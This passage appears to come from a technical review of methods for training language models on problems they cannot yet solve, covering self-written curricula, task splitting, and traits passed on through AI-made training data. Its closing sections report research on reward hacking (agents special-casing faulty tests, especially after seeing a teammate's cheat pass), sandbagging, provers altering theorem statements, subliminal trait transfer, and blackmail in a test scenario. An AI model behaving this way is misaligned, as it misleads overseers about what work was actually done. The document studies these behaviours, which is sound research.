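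The hard problems came from three collections of competition mathematics, MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench. Llama had failed each problem in all 128 attempts, although a limit of 1,024 tokens may have caused some of the failures. Sundaram and colleagues kept half of the hard problems for testing and trained new students on the other half, together with the 128 to 256 problems from the successful rounds.

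| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@32 | HARP, pass@32 | OlympiadBench, pass@32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% | 7.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Hard problems only | 0.5% | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Hard problems only, four times the rollouts | 1.4% | 12.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hard problems and SOAR's problems | 1.7% | 18.9% | 12.3% | 12.0% |
| Hard problems and 128 real MATH problems | 2.1% | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |

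SOAR's problems about doubled pass@32 on MATH compared with direct training. They also helped on OlympiadBench, even though the teachers that wrote them got their rewards from a different collection, HARP. However, the student still solved fewer than 2% of the hard MATH problems in a single attempt. On two of the three collections, 128 ordinary problems from the MATH training set worked at least as well as SOAR's. SOAR is therefore most useful when no such set of ordinary problems exists.

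The comparison with four times the rollouts is unequal because a SOAR run used four machines for 48 to 60 hours, while training a student afterwards took one machine about 12 hours. The search for problems therefore used 16 to 20 times as much machine time as one student's training. The results with extra rollouts also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points.

SOAR also needs students to solve a few hard problems. The untrained model solved 7.5% of the MATH test problems at least once in 32 new attempts, which means the success rates on many of them were low but not zero. If no student ever solved a hard problem, every set would earn the teacher the same reward and the teacher wouldn't learn either. SOAR is therefore a poor fit for situation (b) when there is only one target problem, because the teacher gets no reward until a student solves it.

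Problems from an untrained teacher sometimes worked about as well as those from a trained one, but much less reliably. Training didn't make the teacher better at solving hard problems. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a model can write useful practice problems without being able to solve the hard problems they prepare for.

### Wrong answers that still helped

Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked a sample of the problems from successful rounds and judged 64.6% of them well-posed, but only 32.8% had a correct answer. Sundaram and colleagues infer that the structure and variety of the questions matter more than the accuracy of the answers.

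Wrong answers may do little harm in this set-up. If none of the student's rollouts matches the teacher's wrong answer, the rollouts get nearly equal rewards and the question has little effect. Wrong answers do harm when the student makes the same mistake as the teacher. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the one-third of problems that had correct answers, and training on only those problems would settle this. Wrong answers would do more damage in SFT, where the student imitates every example.

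### Teachers with a proxy reward

Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers with a simpler reward that ignores the real hard problems. It depends only on the student's success rate s on each new problem:

r = 0 if s = 0, and r = 1 − s otherwise

This "learnability" reward is highest for problems that the student solves rarely but at least once. A problem solved once in 32 attempts gets a reward of about 0.97, whether or not the student learns anything useful from it.

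More of the learnability teachers' answers were correct, at 55.5%, but their students' pass@32 on MATH reached only 14.1%, compared with 18.9% for SOAR. Students trained on problems from one of the three learnability teachers made little or no progress on any of the three collections. The other two teachers did better, and some of their problems were highly effective. The learnability teachers' problems were also much less varied. Sundaram and colleagues estimated that each set of 128 effectively contained about 35 distinct questions for an untrained teacher, 32 to 35 for SOAR teachers and 11 for learnability teachers.

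Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, uses a learnability reward for programming tasks. In one role, the model writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. In the other role, as the solver, it must work out the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program. The computer can check the result, so nobody has to supply training examples. R-Zero, also from 2025, uses two similar roles for general reasoning problems. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so it has the weaknesses of using agreement as a reward.

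According to Sancaktar and colleagues, training Absolute Zero's problem-writer added little to training the solver alone. A solver can benefit from a steady supply of checkable problems even if the writer never improves. SOAR's results suggest that training the writer helps more when its reward depends on the solver's progress on a real target task.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPT-Zero, a more recent system of this kind that writes planning problems such as scheduling. One role writes each problem as a description, equations and code. The other role sees only the description and has to recover the equations and write its own code. Standard optimisation software computes the right answer. The writer is rewarded for valid problems with a rich structure, using a target based on problems of medium difficulty. This worked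 better than a reward based on the solve rate. With no outside training examples, OPT-Zero matched the best methods that used them. The software guarantees that the answer is right for the equations, but not that the description matches them.

None of these three systems targets a chosen set of unsolved problems, so their general gains are weak evidence about whether they could help a model solve a particular task it currently can't.

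### Variants of problems the model nearly masters

Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Question Begets Question*, compared starting points for writing new problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on variants of AIME problems over 20 rounds. In each round, the stronger GPT-5-mini rewrote some of the problems, for instance by asking for a different quantity or by making the old answer a given and asking for something else. GPT-5-mini also supplied the new answers, so the trained model wasn't teaching itself.

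The table shows how accuracy on the 2025 and 2026 AIME depended on the problems that GPT-5-mini rewrote. Ordinary GRPO on the original problems reached 11.5%.

| Successes in 16 attempts on the problems to rewrite | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- |
| 8 to 15 | 16.5% |
| 1 to 7 | 11.4% |
| 1 to 15 | 11.9% |

Training worked best on variants of problems that the model usually solved. The variants themselves were not necessarily as easy, because Bao and colleagues chose the ones whose success rate was closest to one half. Variants of harder problems may more often have been too hard for the model, leaving fewer good ones to choose from. Each result comes from a single training run tested three times, so the five-point gap is more convincing than the two-point gain over training on the same variants in random order.

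Bao and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 0% to 5.3% on 499 problems that the model had failed to solve in 16 attempts each. Sixteen failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 17%. The problems also appear to come from the collection used for the model's initial fine-tuning, so it had probably already seen solutions to most of them.

AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, applies the idea to a single target theorem. According to Sundaram and colleagues, a language model writes variations of the theorem, and the system trains on them to prepare for the original. This suits situation (b) particularly well because Lean can check a proof of the target or any variation, so nobody needs to supply proofs in advance. The variations also provide intermediate steps, which a pass-or-fail reward on the target alone does not. TTT-Discover, by contrast,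 needs a graded score for the target.

### Multiple-choice versions of the same problem

A trainer who knows a problem's answer can make the problem easier without changing its content. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) puts each problem into four forms. The easiest offers four possible answers, the next offers ten, the third shows part of the answer, such as "1_ _" for 101, and the last is the original problem. In every form, the model has to write out the full answer, not just a letter. A problem moves to the next form when at least half of the rollouts are correct.

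Guessing makes the first form less informative. Before training, Qwen3-4B was right 33.8% of the time with four options. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it solved only about 12% of the problems, and about two-thirds of the rewards went to lucky guesses. A model that only guessed would get at least four of eight rollouts right about 11% of the time, so a problem can also move up by luck.

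Cog-DRIFT still worked on problems that Qwen had failed in all 64 attempts. It raised Qwen's accuracy on such problems in their original form from 0% to 10.1%, while GRPO raised it to 6.4%. The difference was clearer with a Llama model, whose accuracy rose from 0% to 8.6% with Cog-DRIFT but stayed at 0% with GRPO. NuRL's hints raised it to only 1.4%.

Some of the improvement on other tests may come from practice with multiple choice. Qwen's largest gain was on GPQA, which uses that format, and its accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell slightly. When Chen, Prasad and colleagues used SFT on correct solutions to problems in a single form, accuracy on other hard problems hardly improved, but combining four-option and partly revealed versions raised it from 15.7% to 18.4%.

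They also found that many of the "unsolvable" problems were faulty. GPT-5.4 judged about a third of the 8,922 problems that Qwen never solved to be incomplete or unanswerable, for instance because they referred to a missing picture. The final training set contained only the 958 problems on which GPT-5.4's most common answer matched the answer key. This filter also removed sound problems that GPT-5.4 couldn't solve, so it would be useless for a task that no available model can do.

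### Easier problems without an answer key

STONE, the method in *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), needs no answer key, even for the easier problems. It starts with problems on which the model's answers disagree. For each one, the model writes three simpler related problems and attempts each eight times. STONE keeps up to two whose most common answer appears at least six times. This answer must also differ from the model's usual answer to the original problem, because a match often means the model has just restated the original.

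One copy of the model then gets the original problem together with worked solutions to the easier ones. A second copy sees only the original problem and writes an attempt at it. At each point in that attempt, the first copy assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the second copy learns to match them. This is a form of imitation, not reinforcement learning, and it produces a training signal even when every attempt is wrong.

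Agreement between attempts was more reliable on the easier problems. Of the original problems that Qwen3-4B was unsure about, 28% had no answer that appeared in at least half of the attempts, and the most common answer was wrong on 31% of the rest. Claude Opus 5 judged that 78% of the easier problems STONE kept were well-posed and correctly answered, compared with 27% of those STONE rejected. The share for kept problems was 81% even when Qwen3-4B's most common answer to the original problem was wrong.

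When the models answered without a long reasoning trace, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 54.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 43.6% to 66.3% for Qwen3-8B. When they reasoned at length, the gains were only about three points. Chen, Xiao and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for each benchmark, so the results are somewhat better than a trainer could expect in practice.

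The easier problems hardly improved the first copy's own ability to solve the original problems, so the gains probably came more from general habits of reasoning than from solutions to particular problems. STONE also chose problems that the model answered inconsistently rather than ones it never solved. STONE might raise a success rate enough for reinforcement learning to begin, but the experiments didn't test this.

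### Choosing the difficulty

For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation within a group is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when the success rate p is one half. With eight rollouts, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

This probability is over 99% at p = 50%, about 57% at 10% or 90%, and 8% at 1%. Problems with p between 10% and 90% therefore give useful updates most of the time.

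Sancaktar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems of a single difficulty. Easy problems led to quick early gains, but medium problems led to equal or better overall results, including on harder tests. Learning was much slower on hard problems. The researchers measured difficulty by another model's success rate, so Qwen's own success rate on medium problems was not necessarily 50%.

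The best order is less clear. In the same study, starting with easy problems gave weaker results on harder tests than starting with medium ones, and starting with the hardest gave very different results from run to run. Sundaram and colleagues got better results on MATH by training on easier problems before hard ones. With the same order on HARP and OlympiadBench, accuracy jumped early and then collapsed, and mixing the problems throughout worked better.

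A trainer can't pick the right problems by success rate alone, as the two unhelpful kinds of star graph show. The trainer can start with problems that seem to need the same steps as the hard problems, train briefly on each kind, and check whether pass@k on the hard problems rises. SOAR automates this test. If no kind stands out, Prakash and Buvanesh's mixture is a reasonable fallback, as long as its problems are closely related to the hard ones.

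### Signs of a failing curriculum

The average reward can show that the model is learning only the easy problems. In Prakash and Buvanesh's two failed mixtures, the average levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easier half of the problems and none of the harder half. Trainers should therefore record the reward separately for each level of difficulty.

Training reward can also rise without progress on other problems. Bao and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 variants that GPT-5-mini had written in advance. The training reward rose from about 0.28 to 0.54, while accuracy on new AIME problems never exceeded 12.4%. Regular tests on held-out hard problems would reveal this if they included enough attempts to detect a low success rate.

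A smoothly rising reward may be a bad sign when a model writes its own problems. The learnability teachers' rewards climbed steadily while their problems became more alike. In a typical SOAR run, the reward fell whenever an improved student became the new starting point, because the old problems no longer helped as much. It rose again as the teacher adapted.

People can often read and solve the easier problems even when they can't do the target task, which makes this method easier to oversee than many others. A reviewer can check whether the problems are varied, well-posed and relevant. But a low share of correct answers doesn't necessarily mean the curriculum is failing. SOAR's problems had a lower share of correct answers than the learnability teachers' problems, but students learned more from SOAR's.

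## Splitting the task into parts people can show or check

Easier problems help only if they use the skills that the hard problem needs. A trainer can rarely be sure of this in advance unless the easier problems are parts of the hard one. Splitting a task may also let people contribute, because someone who can't do the whole task may still be able to demonstrate or check a small part of it.

### How splitting creates a signal

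Suppose a task has ten steps and a policy gets each one right half the time. The chance of getting all ten right is

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

A group of eight rollouts then contains a success less than 1% of the time. If the policy practises a single step instead, a group of eight contains both successes and failures over 99% of the time. Once practice raises every step's success rate to 95%, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time, and ordinary reinforcement learning can take over. With 20 steps, the whole task would start at about one success in a million attempts, but each step would be just as easy to practise.

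The calculation assumes that someone knows how to divide the task into steps, that the steps are independent, and that a trainer can check each one separately. Practising the seventh step alone also requires a correct result from the sixth.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed for tasks beyond human scale, assumes that a person can break a piece of the task into smaller pieces and do the smallest ones. In OpenAI's example, defending a computer network breaks down into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. One of the smallest pieces is deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious.

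In each training cycle, a person receives a question, asks copies of the model several sub-questions one at a time, and combines the results into an answer to the original question. The model then learns, by supervised training, to give that answer directly. At first the copies answer at random, so the model learns only from questions that the person can answer alone. In each later cycle the copies are better, so the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person divides questions and combines answers.

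AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search in a similar way, but its reward came from the rules of Go. In iterated amplification, the person's judgment is the only standard, so the model also learns any mistakes the person makes.

The 2018 experiment used five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network, and a short program played the person's part. In one task, the model received a rule σ that rearranges 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after as many as 63 applications. The program used the identity

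σ^2k(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

where σ^k(x) is the result of applying the rule k times to item x. It asked for the result of k applications, then asked the same question about that result. The program could look up single applications, so it could work out two or three without help. Once the model had learned those answers, the program could use them to reach four to seven applications, and so on.

The model trained with iterated amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It took between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, depending on the task, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

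So the cycle can work without correct answers to the full questions. But a programmer could write down exactly how to split each of the five tasks, and Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't show whether people can divide real tasks. The experiment also didn't use reinforcement learning. In a version that did, the person and the copies would score the model's attempts instead of writing answers. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes an overseer who consults the model while rating its proposed actions, so the overseer becomes more capable as the model does. This would provide a reward in situation (c), where nobody can reliably check an answer alone, though the model needs some training before it can help much.

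### Summarising books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a real task with human trainers. A program cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised every passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

People first wrote summaries of short passages for the model to imitate. They then chose the better of two summaries by the model, and these choices trained a reward model for reinforcement learning. At higher levels, people compared each new summary only with the shorter summaries it was based on, so they could judge it without reading the book, which was typically more than 100,000 words long. Collecting the same data on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

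People who had read 40 popular books from 2020 rated the summaries on a seven-point scale. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, and over 15% scored five. On average they were still much worse than human summaries, and they often read like lists of events.

Training on only the opening passages of each book and the summary that combined them worked about as well as training on every level. More training on all levels didn't help, and the last large model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate from level to level, and that each change to the lower summaries gives the higher levels unfamiliar material.

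A separate test covered only the opening passages. A smaller model trained first on 10,000 demonstrations and then, through reinforcement learning, on 10,000 comparisons beat one that imitated 20,000 demonstrations. People also made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote summaries. Demonstrations of small pieces can therefore seed reinforcement learning on a much larger task. But people can summarise books, so this work shows that splitting a task reduces the human effort needed to supervise it, and leaves open whether splitting extends to tasks beyond human ability.

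### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Formal proofs suit this approach particularly well because a program can check both the parts and how they fit together. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A *sketch* uses this to state several intermediate claims, called lemmas or subgoals, without proving them, and derives the theorem from them. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the lemmas, which leaves only the lemmas to prove.

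In December 2024, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* still described splitting realistic proof goals as a significant challenge for language models. A few months later, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used such splits to start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, reasoned about each theorem in ordinary language and wrote a proof sketch that split it into lemmas. A prover with seven billion parameters then tried to prove each lemma, taking the earlier ones as given.

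Ren and colleagues selected theorems that the small prover had failed to prove in one piece, even though it had proved all their lemmas. For each theorem, they joined the lemma proofs into a complete proof and added it to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, which gave them hundreds of examples. They trained a model with 671 billion parameters to imitate these examples, along with simpler proofs, and then trained it with GRPO. They also gave the small prover the lemmas as extra theorems to practise on.

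The trained model proved 88.9% of the test theorems in miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. Most of this ability may have come from splitting the theorems into parts. DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover had together proved 220 of the 244 miniF2F theorems set aside for practice, and the large model added only two. The reinforcement learning used only theorems that the model could already sometimes prove after imitation, so the first successes had to come from the assembled proofs.

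Later systems can split lemmas further. *Hilbert* (2025) first tries to prove a lemma directly and, if that fails, splits it into smaller lemmas, up to a fixed depth. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write sketches and another to prove lemmas. The system splits a lemma again if the prover can't prove it, and revises the sketch if the prover shows that the lemma is false. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, writes sketches only for theorems it has failed to prove in one piece. It adds the resulting proofs to its training data and goes through several rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning.

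The table gives results on PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems in Lean.

| System | Effort per problem | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, April 2025 | 1,024 attempts | 7% |
| Hilbert, September 2025 | 1,840 attempts on average | 70% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, December 2025 | 10 days on one H20 chip | 88% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, March 2026 | Up to 220 attempts | 41.5% |

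The systems use different models and very different amounts of computation, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. *Seed-Prover 1.5* offers a closer comparison. Its prover alone solved 359 of the 660 problems, and the full system solved 580. But the full system also had more computing time and a model that wrote proofs in ordinary language.

Splitting a task can also work without further training. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes a system built around existing general models. When a proof fails, the system revises its whole plan. It solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition and 10 of 23 theorems from doctoral qualifying exams. A trainer could use such a system to produce seed examples for training a weaker policy.

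### Chains of short problems

A trainer can also do the reverse and join short problems with known answers into long ones. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked school mathematics problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10, which determines the price of a wallet in the next problem. The buyer is $5 short, and that 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter in the problem after that. The reward depends only on the last answer, so nobody has to write or check a long solution.

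Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. The table compares this with other training that used the same amount of computation.

| Training | One problem | Chain of two | Chain of three | Chain of four | Chain of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
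| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Lengths one to five in order | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The first row shows how badly the assumption of independent steps can fail. A model that solves 82.8% of single problems should solve 68.5% of chains of two and 38.9% of chains of five, but this one solved 35.1% and 3.6%. Motwani and colleagues explain the gap by a separate skill of keeping track of earlier results. They write the chance of being right through step j as

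s_j = p · σ_j · s_(j−1)

where p is the success rate on a single problem and σ_j is the reliability of carrying results forward to step j. For chains of two, the figures in the table imply that training in order raised σ_2 from about 0.51 to 0.79, while p rose only from 0.83 to 0.86. Most of the improvement therefore came from joining the steps. Practice on single problems hardly affected the longer chains, so a trainer who splits a task has to train the joins as well as the parts.

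Mixing all the lengths did worse than no training, although mixing difficulties solved Prakash and Buvanesh's graph task. The best order evidently depends on the task.

Motwani and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which each step has its own parameters, apart from the shared skill p. If the policy trains only on chains of length H, the number of rollouts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with H, because successes become rare. If it masters each length before moving to the next, the number grows only in proportion to H. To complete ten steps half the time, a policy must get each step right about 93% of the time, so even at the end of training about one rollout in 15 fails at the newest step, which is enough to learn from. The result assumes the policy doesn't forget the shorter chains.

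Some of the skill carried over to ordinary problems. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 5.1% to 10.5%. Training on single problems raised it to 6.9%, which is about one fewer correct answer out of 30. The trained model also did much better than the original model on chains of six to eight problems, even when both had 128 attempts. But it started with some successes at every length it trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that chains can get training started when a model has no successes.

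### Insight that may not divide

Some problems may require an idea that a person can only have while considering the whole problem. Iterated amplification repeatedly splits every question into smaller parts, so a single part that nobody can split or solve could stop the process.

The research organisation Ought tested this with people in 2018. *Solving math problems by relay* describes the experiment, in which each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had never seen the problem. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player sometimes received ten pages of notes and spent the whole turn reading them. That player made the most progress when earlier players had left a self-contained step to do, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

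The organisers couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame. Language models don't face the same time limit, since they can read ten pages in seconds. They still need someone to identify the self-contained step, which was the harder part of the relay.

Christiano and colleagues reply that a split doesn't have to be efficient. Even if ten copies of a model working together do only slightly better than one, their answers are still worth learning from. The trained model also answers questions without splitting them, so it can learn to treat a problem as a whole even if its training examples were put together from separate parts. This reply works only where splitting helps at least a little.

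### Right parts and a wrong whole

Errors can also accumulate. If each part is right 95% of the time, a task with 100 parts succeeds less than 1% of the time. A reliable verifier for each part removes most of this problem, because the system can retry a part until it passes. If a judge checks the parts, its mistakes accumulate instead.

Even small pieces of reasoning can be hard to judge alone. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, each participant saw only one step of an argument. Their verdicts exposed some false arguments, but participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even when the argument had only one to five steps. In a large system of helpers, each level also chooses which answers to pass on, so a persuasive wrong answer may get through more levels than a correct but less persuasive one, even if everyone is trying to help.

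Parts that each look right can also add up to a wrong whole. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but Wu and colleagues' model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A reader who checked the summary against the passage could easily have approved it. Wu and colleagues give a harder case, in which many small details show two characters slowly falling in love. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the summaries miss the book's main theme even though each one is reasonable.

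Lean prevents this kind of failure within a proof, but the formal statement can still be wrong. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that some of its proofs of Erdős problems established only a trivial or simplified version for this reason. A policy may also alter the theorem or add an assumption to make the proof easier. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* therefore compares the structure of the theorem in the finished proof with the original and rejects any mismatch.

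### Finding a good split

The person or model dividing the task may not know a good way to divide it. For an unsolved math problem, finding the right lemmas may be most of the work. A model can learn to split tasks by reinforcement learning, but if it is rewarded only for finished proofs and never finds a useful split, it again has no successes to reinforce.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* avoids this by rewarding the sketch before anyone proves the lemmas. A sketch earns 1 if it has at least three lemmas, Lean accepts its structure, and a language model gives it a quality score of at least 0.7. Otherwise it earns −1. The score depends partly on whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem. Another model checks each lemma for errors, and one false lemma is enough to reject the sketch.

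These judgments can be wrong, and the sketch-writer could learn to exploit them. But Lean still checks the finished proof, so a bad sketch that the judge approves wastes computing time without producing a false theorem. In situation (c), nothing would catch the mistake later, so a poor split could shape everything the policy learns.

A system can also reduce how much splitting it has to do. *DreamProver* (2026) keeps a library of lemmas from earlier proofs. As the library grows, the system can prove more of its training theorems directly or after only one round of splitting.

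### What an overseer gains

A successful rollout or an AI-written example is one long piece of work, which may be too hard for an overseer to follow. Splitting the task lets people inspect or redo any part. In the book experiment, someone who doubted a statement in the final summary could trace it through the lower summaries to the original text. With proofs in the style of *Seed-Prover* (2025), an earlier version of ByteDance's system, a reader can see which lemmas the system has proved and which are still open.

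Splitting a task may also make a model's stated reasoning more trustworthy. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model-generated reasoning* compares answering sub-questions separately with writing one chain of reasoning. Answering separately gave a more faithful account of why the model reached its conclusion, but was somewhat less accurate.

These advantages can disappear during training. In iterated amplification, the model learns to give the final answer directly. People can inspect the examples it learned from, but they can't inspect its own method, which may differ completely from the split that produced those examples. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had a mild form of this problem, as its proofs often left out the lemmas in its own plan. Ren and colleagues added a reward, early in training, for including every planned lemma, which kept the parts visible and made the proofs more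 accurate, especially on complex theorems.

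## What AI-made training examples pass on besides the skill

People who can't do a task usually can't vouch for the method in an AI system's demonstration of it. A verifier solves only part of this problem, because a policy that imitates the demonstration learns from all of its text, including parts the verifier doesn't check. The demonstration can therefore pass on errors, habits and hidden traits along with the skill.

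An error is a wrong step, such as the faulty reasoning that Deng's reviewers found behind most of the correct answers they checked. Reinforcement learning tends to remove errors that lower the reward, but other errors can remain.

AI-made examples can pass on habits, which are ways of working visible in the examples. One robot policy that learned from a program's jerky movements stayed jerky after reinforcement learning, because smoothness earned no reward. People can sometimes spot a bad habit in a task they can't do themselves, such as a program's special rule for one test input.

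A hidden trait is a tendency of the demonstrator that is not visible in its examples. It may appear only in situations unlike the training task. A capable model could also hold back its good attempts and so seem unable to do the task.

### A preference passed on through numbers

The clearest evidence that AI-made examples can pass on hidden traits is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in July 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and tests its limits. Experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats and think about them all the time, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any continuation that is badly formatted or contains anything except numbers and separators. They then use SFT to train a student model, which never sees the instruction, to produce the remaining lists.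 When asked about its favourite animal, the student may now choose cats.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found it for only four animals.

The filter fails because it removes words about cats, while the signal is in the teacher's choice of numbers. Zur and colleagues hypothesize that tokens are entangled, so training that makes certain numbers more likely also makes "cat" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the tokens the teacher and student would have predicted differently, and it disappeared when they left those tokens out of training. That remedy would be hard to use on a seed, because the places where the two models differ include the steps the student needs to learn.

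Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, describe subliminal learning as a transfer between models with the same initialization, meaning that they start from the same parameters. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose training has moved its parameters by a small amount v. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about Jv, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes a small step of size η towards the teacher's output, its parameters change by

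Δθ = η · JᵀJv

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

v · Δθ = η · |Jv|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the direction of the teacher's training, even if the input is unrelated to what the teacher learned. The calculation doesn't apply if the two models have different base parameters. It also doesn't strictly cover the cat experiment, where the teacher's preference came from an instruction rather than a change in its parameters.

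The calculation gives a direction but not a size, and Nief and colleagues found that the size depends heavily on the training method. Their students used LoRA, a method that leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can have. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weaker at much lower or higher ranks, and it disappeared when training updated all of the student's weights. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect.

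The result also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The table gives the highest share of answers that mentioned wolves, across ranks 2 to 256, after training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher. Before training, 8.9% of answers mentioned wolves.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
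| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA, which is reassuring for trainers who update all of a model's weights. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it isn't clear whether this explains the effect in the GPT models. The effect is also easy to miss because it depends on the prompt. A trainer who tested the ChatGPT-prompted student with Qwen's prompt would have found almost no mention of wolves.

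### Seeds from the policy or its relatives

In the number experiment, the teacher and student are the same model, and only the teacher gets the special instruction. The setup is very similar when a policy writes its own seeds with extra help. In STaR's rationalization step, for example, the prompt includes the answer, which the trainer deletes before training. If a helper prompt also told the model to do whatever it takes to pass the tests, deleting that instruction before training might not remove its influence. Trainers should therefore keep helper prompts as close as possible to the ordinary prompt.

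Training a policy on attempts it made under its ordinary prompt is less likely to introduce a new trait, because the teacher and student are the same. It can still strengthen traits the policy already has.

Two models from the same family don't necessarily share starting parameters. A reasoning model shares them with the base model it came from, but two Qwen2.5 models of different sizes can't have identical parameters. Subliminal learning in this strict sense therefore wouldn't occur between Yuan and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and 7-billion-parameter student, though the student could still copy anything visible in the teacher's solutions.

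### Traits that survived filtering in Gemini

Related problems arise outside artificial experiments. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on Gemini's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits appeared to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team hadn't expected this and doesn't claim it holds for other model families.

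Engels and Nanda, from the same team, then asked why removing bad examples from SFT data often works poorly. They studied three traits that Gemini had after SFT and other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Comparing Gemini's training with Olmo's, they found that date confusion and blackmail came largely from the model that wrote the SFT responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed these two traits, but dropping the prompts did not. Negative emotion depended less on which model wrote the responses.

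Dropping the responses to those prompts should have worked if they were the only source of the traits. The same teacher's other responses may have carried the traits too, and the new responses may have actively taught something else. Engels and Nanda don't know which examples are responsible. They consider seven hypotheses, including subliminal learning and the possibility that some examples contain forms of the trait too mild for a filter to catch.

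This is the best evidence here that a demonstrator's unwanted traits can pass through realistic training data. But Gemini's SFT data covers many kinds of request, while a seed may be a few hundred solutions to one kind of problem. Such a small set probably passes on less, although these experiments don't show how few examples would be enough to pass on a trait.

### Cheats that spread through accepted work

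A pool of seeds contains only attempts that a verifier accepted, so a cheat that fools the verifier can enter the pool as an example to follow. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when AI agents see such cheats. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass all the tests. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

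In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read their teammates' code and see which submissions had passed. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had passed.

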